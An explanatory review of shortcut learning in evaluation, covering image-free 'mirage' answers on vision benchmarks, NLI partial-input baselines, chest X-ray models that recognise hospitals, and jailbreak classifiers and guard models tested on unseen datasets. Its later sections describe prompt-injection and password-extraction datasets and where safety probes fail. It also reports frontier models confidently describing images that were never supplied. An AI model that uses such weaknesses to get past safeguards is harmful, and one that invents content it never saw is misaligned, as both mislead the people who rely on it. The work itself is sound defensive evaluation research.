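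On VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms and objects in videos, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 out of 100. One pattern a model could learn is that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, the same training barely changed the score (from 34.2 to 33.6), even though GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. GPT-4o probably relied mostly on what it already knew.

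### Guessing, and answering as if there were an image

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to frontier models with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time instead of pointing out that the image was missing. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. The researchers call such an invented image a mirage. The models' explanations read just like those for real images, so reading them is not a reliable way to tell whether a model used the picture.

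They then compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 a question without its image. In "mirage mode" they used the same prompt as when the image was present, including the instruction to answer from the image. In "guess mode" they added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, mirage mode did better in 23 subjects, guess mode in 5, and the two tied in 2.

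People who build benchmarks often ask models to guess without the image, then discard the questions the models get right. If models do worse when told to guess, this screening will miss some questions that they can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro removed questions that text-only models could answer, yet GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the benchmark's 1,730 questions correctly in mirage mode.

It is less clear why the two modes differ. Asadi and colleagues think a model in mirage mode draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when openly guessing, but they acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. They also compared the modes in only one model, and the added instruction may simply have made it more cautious.

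In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the wording of the question, and in the other it builds an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They trained probes on the activations of two open models while images were present. The probes could partly predict which answers would stay the same, in similar words, without the image. But an answer can also stay the same because the image confirms what the question already suggested. They leave a causal test of their two-part explanation to future work.

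Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly in mirage mode. For three benchmarks and three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions. With images, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy benchmark then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing on five-option questions.

A score below chance indicates that the cleaning itself affects the result. Cleaning removes questions the models guessed correctly by luck along with questions that give away the answer, and it keeps questions whose wording points the models to a wrong answer. The researchers warn against reading the cleaned scores as absolute measures of visual ability, and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

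### What a partial-input baseline proves

A successful partial-input baseline proves that a shortcut is available, but not that a model with the full input uses it. The baseline is a different model, and it had nothing else to learn from. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares this to a student whose exercises contain giveaways. A student who sees only half of each exercise has to use the giveaways, but one who sees the whole exercise may still learn the subject properly.

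They tested this on SNLI and a related dataset. They chose examples that simple models could solve, mostly from one sentence, and rewrote the rest of the input by hand so that the right answer changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise put the girl in a green field, so the right answer was contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox carried her through the Sahara, which changed the answer to entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times.

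RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary data with its artifacts, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, compared with 91% on the normal test set. So it was using the premise most of the time. It did much worse when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment (42%), and Srikanth and Rudinger accept that artifacts sometimes overrode the premise. They conclude that a strong baseline is a reason to examine the model more closely.

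Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated that closer look in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replace the premise with one from a random other example, which nearly always makes the correct answer "neutral", and count how often the model changes its original answer of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, models with only part of the input also scored very well, but models with the full input changed their answers in at least 97% of cases. The partial-input score was therefore a poor guide to whether the full-input models used the rest of the input.

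In one experiment, they trained the T5-large model on MultiNLI twice, once normally and once with some mismatched pairs added and labelled neutral. The normally trained version changed its answer for 71.5% of swapped premises and the other for 99.7%, but this large difference didn't show up in their accuracy on the standard test, which was 89.3% for both.

A model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would pass the swap test, because random sentences rarely share words. The test also doesn't work on SNLI, where so many captions describe a man or a woman doing something that a random premise often contradicts the hypothesis. For images, *PSF-Med* (2026) describes a similar test that substitutes another patient's image and records whether the answer changes.

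The opposite mistake is to treat a failed baseline as proof that a dataset is clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrate this with an altered version of SNLI. They copy each example three times, once for each label, and replace the premise with the name of the label. Every hypothesis appears equally often with each label, so a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance. A model given both parts can get a perfect score because the premise names the label.

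A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, but they also describe one that it would miss. They add one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and only the combination reveals the label. For example, A with B means entailment, but A with F and C with B both mean contradiction. The premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines therefore both fail, although the dataset is trivial for a model that sees both words.

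Something similar happens in the real SNLI. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. In one case the extra word was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The word "camera" doesn't establish whether a boy is crying, but children in SNLI's captions often smile at cameras, and the model correctly answered "contradiction".

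A baseline can also fail because it is too weak. Brown and colleagues tested a text-only model on MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had selected questions that need the image, and on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Before any training on the test questions, the model scored close to the 25% chance level on both, so the two benchmarks looked equally sound. Training on the questions then raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues therefore treat even the higher score as a lower bound on what a stronger text-only model could achieve.

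## Tests at hospitals the model had never seen

Researchers can test a chest X-ray model on images from a hospital it has never seen, where the ability to recognise the old hospitals should be of little use. This is a new-source test, which medical researchers also call external validation. It is useful for X-rays because, unlike a sentence pair with a premise that researchers can hide, an X-ray has no single part they can remove to conceal which hospital took it.

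### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems:

| Source | X-rays | Patients | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 39 (1.0%) |

The researchers give two likely reasons for Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used.

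The researchers trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. These are the AUCs on X-rays that the networks had not seen:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays scored 0.931 on a pooled test set from the same two sources, which on its own would suggest an excellent detector. At Indiana it scored 0.815, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.001). But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones, both lower than its pooled score.

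### Why the hospital alone scores about 0.86

This is possible because AUC compares pairs of X-rays, and in a pooled test set most pairs come from different hospitals. Imagine a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. Let a be the share of positives that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of negatives that come from NIH. For a random pair of one positive and one negative, there are three possibilities:

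- The positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, with probability ab. The program ranks them correctly.
- Both are from the same hospital, with probability a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. The program gives them equal scores, which counts as half a success.
- The positive is from NIH and the negative from Mount Sinai, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The program ranks them the wrong way round.

Adding up the successes gives:

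AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positives, so a is 0.915. NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 negatives, so b is 0.799. The AUC is therefore about 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran such a program on their pooled test set, which had slightly different proportions, and it scored 0.861. They added this comparison only after external review of their analysis.

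The same arithmetic accounts for the 0.931. In about 73% of pairs, the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Both X-rays come from Mount Sinai in 18.4% of pairs and from NIH in 6.8%. A network that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and ranked X-rays from the same hospital as well as the jointly trained network did, would have an AUC of about 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or 0.929. The pooled score is therefore no evidence of any skill at finding pneumonia beyond what the two separate scores already show, though the close match doesn't prove that the real network worked this way.

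The network did about as well when it was tested in Indiana as it had within Mount Sinai, so it would be misleading to say that it got worse. In Indiana it no longer had the advantage of comparing patients from hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia.

### Changing the difference between the hospitals

Mount Sinai and NIH differ in many ways besides their rates of pneumonia. To isolate the effect of the rates, Zech and colleagues put together five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Men and women had equal rates. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The column for the hospital alone comes from the formula above, assuming that each hospital supplied half of the test X-rays:

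| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | At NIH | AUC of hospital alone | Network's held-in AUC | Network's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained with equal rates scored about the same on held-in data and at Indiana. A larger difference in either direction raised the held-in score and lowered the Indiana score. A developer who picked the network with the best held-in score would have chosen the one that did worst at Indiana.

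This experiment is stronger evidence than the natural comparison because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect on the scores. The rise in the held-in score is well established, but the fall at Indiana is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for the first cohort and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one).

The network that identified the hospital in over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images also did so for 95.6% of those from Indiana. It relied heavily on the metal left-right markers, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

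Data from a single hospital can also contain a confounder of this kind. Another network sorted 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai into inpatient and emergency cases without error. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1%, against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they later looked through the images. A developer who trains and tests a system for use at one hospital could therefore have the same problem, without data from a second hospital that might make them suspect it.

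### What 39 positive cases can show

The two networks that were each trained at a single hospital had mixed results. Each did significantly worse at the other's hospital, but neither did significantly worse at Indiana, where the NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.725 (p = 0.58) and the Mount Sinai network's from 0.802 to 0.756 (p = 0.27). Networks performed significantly better on test data from where they were trained than on outside data in three of the five comparisons that Zech and colleagues considered natural.

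With only 39 positive cases at Indiana, these results are weak evidence either way. The 95% interval for the NIH network's AUC there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so its AUC may have fallen by 0.1 or may even have risen. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC at Indiana, so the extra data may have helped despite the confounding, but again the intervals overlap.

An external score also depends on who the new patients are and how their X-rays were labelled. Zech and colleagues point out that a network trained on noisy labels could do better on an outside set in which a doctor had picked clear examples. The jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.815 at Indiana but was not a useful screening tool. At a threshold that caught 38 of Indiana's 39 cases, it also flagged 77% of the X-rays without pneumonia, so only about one in 77 flagged X-rays was a real case.

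### COVID-19 cases and controls from different sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. They often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. In the formula for the hospital-only AUC, a and b are then both 1, so a program that recognises the source gets a perfect score. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this arrangement worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

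They wanted to learn what such networks rely on. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they had to recreate the published models because the models' developers had released instructions for making them but not the trained networks. To allow for randomness in training, they built and examined hundreds of variants.

They built their first dataset to resemble the ones in common use. Its 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other websites, and its negatives were the 112,120 X-rays from NIH. They designed the second dataset to be less confounded. It had 1,596 positive X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital in the same region, and the same research team published both sets.

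Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on images from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well on its own images and poorly on the first. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the second dataset to offer fewer shortcuts because its images came from a single region. Its positives still came from several hospitals and its negatives from one, and the positives and negatives covered different periods.

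A fall in performance can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested three:

- The networks might have been too complex. A smaller network and a simple statistical model fitted to fixed image features had the same problem.
- The original networks predicted 14 other findings along with COVID-19. Networks that predicted only COVID-19 did not generalise better.
- The label might have meant different things in the two datasets. Images from scientific papers probably show visible signs of the disease, while the Spanish label came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. When the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, the gap remained.

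They concluded that shortcuts were the best remaining explanation and then looked for them, first with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges or the diaphragm.

Saliency maps can be hard to interpret, so the researchers also trained a second kind of network to make COVID-negative images look positive and positive images look negative. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but it often changed the markers and borders too. The altered images reliably fooled the original detectors, so the network had changed most of the features the detectors used.

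### Swapping the markers

The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million (13.85 in log odds) for the negative image and fell by a factor of almost 300 (5.63 in log odds) for the positive one.

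Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's output, so as a control the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size between the images. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. The effect was therefore specific to the markers and not a general reaction to edited images.

A similar experiment tested the patient's position. In the positive images, the shoulders tended to be at the very top of the picture. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners multiplied the estimated odds of COVID-19 by about 700, again a larger increase than almost all of 1,000 random patches produced.

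These numbers come from individual images, so we can't use them to estimate how often a marker would change a diagnosis. But combined with the drop in performance on the second dataset, they are much stronger evidence than either result alone. The external test shows that some of what the network learned didn't work on new data, and the edits identify features it used that have nothing to do with the disease.

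### Shortcuts that carry over to the new hospital

DeGrave and colleagues warn that a network can score well on external data without having learned to recognise the disease, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, and both also worked well on the external data. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector can score better on both by recognising sex. The difference in patient positioning also appeared in both datasets, and the detectors were already known to respond to it.

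This is why the researchers attribute only a minority of their networks' performance to real signs of COVID-19. Half of that performance disappeared on the new data, and shortcuts that carried over must explain some of the rest, though they did not measure how much.

The formula for the hospital-only AUC applies to any yes-or-no feature. A program that looks only for the feature has an AUC equal to the average of the share of positives that have it and the share of negatives that lack it. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, staff use a portable machine for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without. A network that recognises only portable scans will have an AUC of (0.8 + 0.7)/2, or 0.75, at both hospitals, so an external test will not reveal that it hasn't learned to recognise pneumonia.

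Such a network would be of little use, since the staff already know which machine they used. Zech and colleagues give portable scanners and the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs as examples of confounders that might generalise well but have limited clinical value. In an article by his department, the Allen School (2021), DeGrave discusses a network that infers from an X-ray that a patient is old and so more likely to have COVID-19. He says this shortcut is not exactly wrong, but a doctor would expect the result to reflect signs of disease in the image. A doctor who also allowed for the patient's age would be counting it twice.

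### Cropping the images to the lungs

Cropping the images could remove the shortcuts if they were mainly markers and shoulders. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) used software to find the lungs and cropped each X-ray to a box around them. Several earlier studies had taken their pneumonia cases from children aged one to five and their COVID-19 cases from adults, so a network could have sorted the images by ribcage size. To remove this and other confounders, Ben Ahmed and colleagues avoided these images and ones copied from publications.

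Researchers trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, using German X-rays for COVID-19 and NIH X-rays for the other pneumonias. Its AUC was 1.00 on images from the same sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. The second score is below chance, which suggests that whatever the network had learned tended to predict the wrong diagnosis in the new data. The perfect score was also suspicious, because radiologists do not reliably diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone.

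When both classes came from Valencia, the AUC was 0.96 on held-in images and 0.63 on images from new sources. The drop is still large, but the second network may have learned some real signs of disease. Ben Ahmed and colleagues caution that they had too few sources to be sure that differences between sources explain the whole drop.

They also suspected that some confounders had carried over. The network trained on Spanish cases identified 88% of the COVID-19 cases from Arkansas, and the one trained on German cases identified 68%. Neither network had seen the Arkansas cases before. This is weak evidence because the Arkansas collection contained only positive cases, so a network that called every image COVID-19 would have scored 100%.

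Finally, they trained the first network further on 160 images from two of the new sources, and it improved on those sources. But those sources were no longer new to it, so the improvement could have come from learning their shortcuts. Maps of the regions that influenced its answers were inconclusive.

Later work helps explain why cropping was not enough. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify which of four large collections an X-ray came from, using only a small square from the centre of each image. With a square of 8 by 8 pixels, a network still chose the right collection 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could tell one pair of collections from the other pair with 99.6% accuracy. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that contrast and sharpness,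 which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts. Cropping can't remove them because they are properties of the lung image itself.

### Adding another hospital to the training data

DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. This prevents worst-case confounding, but Mount Sinai and NIH both did so, and the hospital was still a useful clue to whether a patient had pneumonia because their rates of the disease differed.

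Compton and colleagues tested how often adding training data from a second hospital does harm. They compared networks trained on one collection with networks trained on two, for nine labels and every combination of the four collections, and tested them on both hospitals. They split the test patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and measured each network's accuracy on the group where it did worst. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy, even though the added data came from one of the hospitals in the test.

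In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose labels could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the others, as one would expect if the network had started using hospital identity. One could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the networks' internal activations, even for hospitals absent from the training data, but that alone wouldn't show that the networks used this information.

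An obvious remedy is to discard some healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the rates match. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had made the result worse, this improved the result 45 times, but training on the balanced pair beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of these. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that rebalancing worked better when combined with training that separates the confounder from the disease in the network's internal representation. They also found differences between the networks' representations that did not show up in the classification scores.

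### How to read a fall, and how to read a pass

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four collections and tested them on all four. These are the average AUCs across six labels for the design that did best on held-in data in three of the four collections:

| Trained on | CheXpert (Stanford) | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | NIH | PadChest (Spain) |
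|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| NIH | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

The held-in scores lie on the diagonal, and every other score in the same row is lower. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR were labelled with the same program, so different labelling software cannot explain the poor results when models trained on one were tested on the other. But the sizes of the drops are unreliable, because Rafferty and Rajan trained each design once on each collection, and similar designs gave very different results. Of two closely related networks trained on CheXpert, one scored 0.590 on PadChest and the other scored 0.880, higher than its own held-in score.

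A drop in performance on new data does not prove that a model learned a shortcut. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, a network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. The researchers considered vaccination, disease severity and the patients' ages as possible reasons, along with poor generalisation. Even a network that had learned only real signs of COVID-19 could do worse if the new patients had milder disease.

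Performance does not always fall sharply on outside data. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* includes a network for chest CT scans with an AUC of 0.91 on held-in data and 0.90 on outside data, and a prostate cancer detector whose AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91. These results are encouraging, and they are better evidence than a held-in score alone. Many developers don't have outside results. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) could confirm independent external validation in only 24.5% of 705 studies.

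Developers with an outside test can often check whether a suspected shortcut would have failed at the new hospital without examining the network's internals. If they know which patients had portable scans, for example, they can calculate the AUC of predicting the diagnosis from that fact alone at both hospitals, as Zech and colleagues did for the hospital itself. If the AUC is 0.75 at the old hospital and 0.5 at the new one, a network that relies on portable scans should do noticeably worse at the new one. If it is 0.75 at both, the external test cannot rule that shortcut out. Testing on several outside sources makes it more likely that the shortcut will stop predicting the diagnosis in at least one of them. Researchers also test jailbreak classifiers on several sources, by leaving out one dataset at a time.

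## Jailbreak classifiers tested on datasets they had never seen

In jailbreak detection, a prompt's source dataset can be a confounder, like the hospital in the X-ray studies. Developers often take attacks from some datasets and harmless prompts from others, so a classifier can guess the label by recognising the dataset.

The link between source and label is often closer than it was for hospitals. Fomin merged the smallest of the 18 pooled datasets into a very similar one, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and two of the other six are more than 90% malicious. A program that recognised each prompt's dataset and gave the more common label there would be right about 90% of the time, even if it ignored what the prompt was for. If it ranked prompts by the share of malicious ones in their dataset, its AUC would be about 0.97, compared with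 0.861 for recognising the hospital in the pneumonia study.

Some datasets are easy to recognise. Mosscap is a collection of roughly 10,000 attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and every prompt opens with the same instruction to keep the password secret. A classifier could label them all correctly by recognising that instruction.

In this pool, "malicious" covers requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material a language model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page.

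### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The main probe uses the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin divided the pooled data at random into five parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four. The probe's AUC was 0.996.

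In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, Fomin trained the probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC over all the predictions was 0.912. Given a malicious and a harmless prompt, the probe therefore ranked them in the wrong order about 88 times in 1,000, instead of 4. The gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Even a probe on the larger Llama-3.3-70B reached only 0.910 under LODO.

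These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Only some of the datasets have an official test set for the held-in column:

| Dataset | Contents | Malicious | Held-in accuracy | LODO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 100% | – | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 100% | – | 42.8% |
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in tool results | 100% | – | 98.9% |
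| BIPIA | Instructions planted in emails, code and tables | 95% | – | 63.1% |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed attacks and harmless prompts | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed attacks and harmless prompts | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Enron | Company emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 0% | – | 99.6% |

Every prompt in HarmBench is malicious, so accuracy is the same as recall, and the probe missed more than half of the prompts. It caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. It raised false alarms on about 17% of the Enron emails, which are all harmless.

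The results also depend on details that appear unimportant in cross-validation. When Fomin read the activations a few tokens later, recall on HarmBench rose to 65.0%, but recall on LLMail, a set of emails with planted instructions, fell from 71.4% to 29.1%. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, although its AUC in cross-validation was 0.998.

Recognising the dataset is only part of the problem. About half of the Jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so knowing that a prompt comes from that dataset doesn't help the probe label it. Yet accuracy on these prompts fell by 25 points when Fomin left the dataset out of training. With the dataset included, the probe must have learned a way to separate its malicious prompts from its harmless ones that it could not learn from the other datasets. Across the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, the average gap was 12.5 points.

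The overall LODO figure pools scores from separately trained probes, and a score of 0.4 from one may not mean the same as 0.4 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. Some of the fall in AUC may therefore come from inconsistent scales, though these would also be a problem for an operator who has to choose one threshold in advance. Inconsistent scales can't explain the whole fall, since the AUC within BIPIA alone was only 0.655.

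LODO can also be too lenient, because leaving out one dataset keeps any similar ones in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. About a tenth of the prompts, all harmless, had exact duplicates in other datasets, and leaving out one dataset does not remove those copies. LODO also does not measure how well a classifier resists attackers who adapt to it.

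Other researchers have found that performance drops by very different amounts on new datasets. Probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but lost 15 to 99 points on other datasets. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which follows signs of harm through a model's layers, lost only 4 to 8 points of F1 when trained on one dataset and tested on others. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged examples that are truly harmful.

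### Which features depend on a single dataset

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right for 89.1% of prompts when it used the activations directly. It was right for 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given text. Random guessing would be right for 5.6%. As with the network that identified hospitals from X-rays, this shows that the activations contain information about a prompt's source, but not that the safety probe uses it.

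Fomin then looked for features whose importance depended on a particular dataset. A linear probe gives each feature a coefficient, which is the weight it has in the final score. If w is a feature's coefficient after training on everything, and w₋ᵢ its coefficient after training without dataset i, then:

retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

Suppose a feature's coefficient is 2.0 with all the data and stays close to that when most datasets are left out one at a time, but falls to 0.1 without Mosscap. Its retention is 0.05, so nearly all of its weight came from having Mosscap in the training data. A negative retention means the feature switched from being evidence of malice to being evidence against it, or the reverse.

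Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts. Eight of the 14 did little to separate malicious from harmless prompts. The other six were active much more often on one kind of prompt than the other, so they would have looked like good evidence to someone who only counted how often each feature was active. The share of the 50 features classed as shortcuts rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

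Low retention is a reason to suspect a feature, but legitimate features can have it too. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, even a perfect sign of that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

Removing the 14 features barely changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets under LODO, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. If these features had caused the gap, removing them should have narrowed it. Fomin suggests that other features carried much of the same information, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

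A probe could also do worse on a new dataset without having relied on a shortcut, because the datasets contain different kinds of attack and their makers may have disagreed about what counts as malicious. The kind of attack can't fully explain the results, though, because recall differed by 48 points between AdvBench and HarmBench.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Researchers have developed several methods for training models that work on new sources. Fomin tried seven, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last one in this table on Gemma-3-27B:

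| Remedy | Change in overall LODO result (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise internal representations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets slightly more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within datasets | 0.0 |
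| Remove 22 features with low retention | +0.7 |

The first method's results varied from one training run to another. Fomin tuned the methods only to a reasonable extent, so better settings may exist.

Removing the 16 directions is the most informative of these experiments. It lowered the LODO result by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. The effects on single datasets were large and went both ways: accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. If information about the dataset were separate from information about harm, removing it should have helped or made no difference. Fomin concludes that the two partly overlap, so a method that deletes one will damage the other.

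In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later improved the results somewhat by adding a short instruction after the user's message, telling the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign. They read the activations at the end of this instruction. Under LODO on 13 benchmarks, the method raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B.

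On the first two models, an instruction to classify the message as "A" or "B", with neither label explained, worked about as well as naming the real categories. The improvement in AUC therefore came mostly from asking for a classification at all, so David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself. Naming the real categories did help when few false alarms were allowed.

### Published and new prompts in guard models

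Developers can't easily run LODO on a guard model that another company has already trained. They can test it on new prompts instead. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared the accuracy of public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. These are five of the ten models tested:

| Guard model | Published prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts only, both sets |
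|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

The gap was 57.2 points for Qwen3Guard but only 6.5 for Granite Guardian 3.2. Young argues that buyers should judge guard models mainly by how well they generalise and recommends considering those with small gaps.

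However, about 38% of the prompts in the published set are harmless, compared with 7% in the new one. Overall, Llama Guard 3 (8B) passed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones. If those rates had been the same in both sets, its accuracy would still have fallen from about 51% to 27%, so the change in proportions explains nearly all of its gap. By the same calculation, the change explains only about 3 points of Qwen3Guard's 57-point gap.

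The different proportions also make the small gaps less impressive. The two models with the smallest gaps made the most mistakes on harmless prompts, and a model that flags too readily has an advantage on a set that is 93% harmful. Granite Guardian's 6.5-point gap is smaller than Young's margin of error for the new prompts (±8.2 points).

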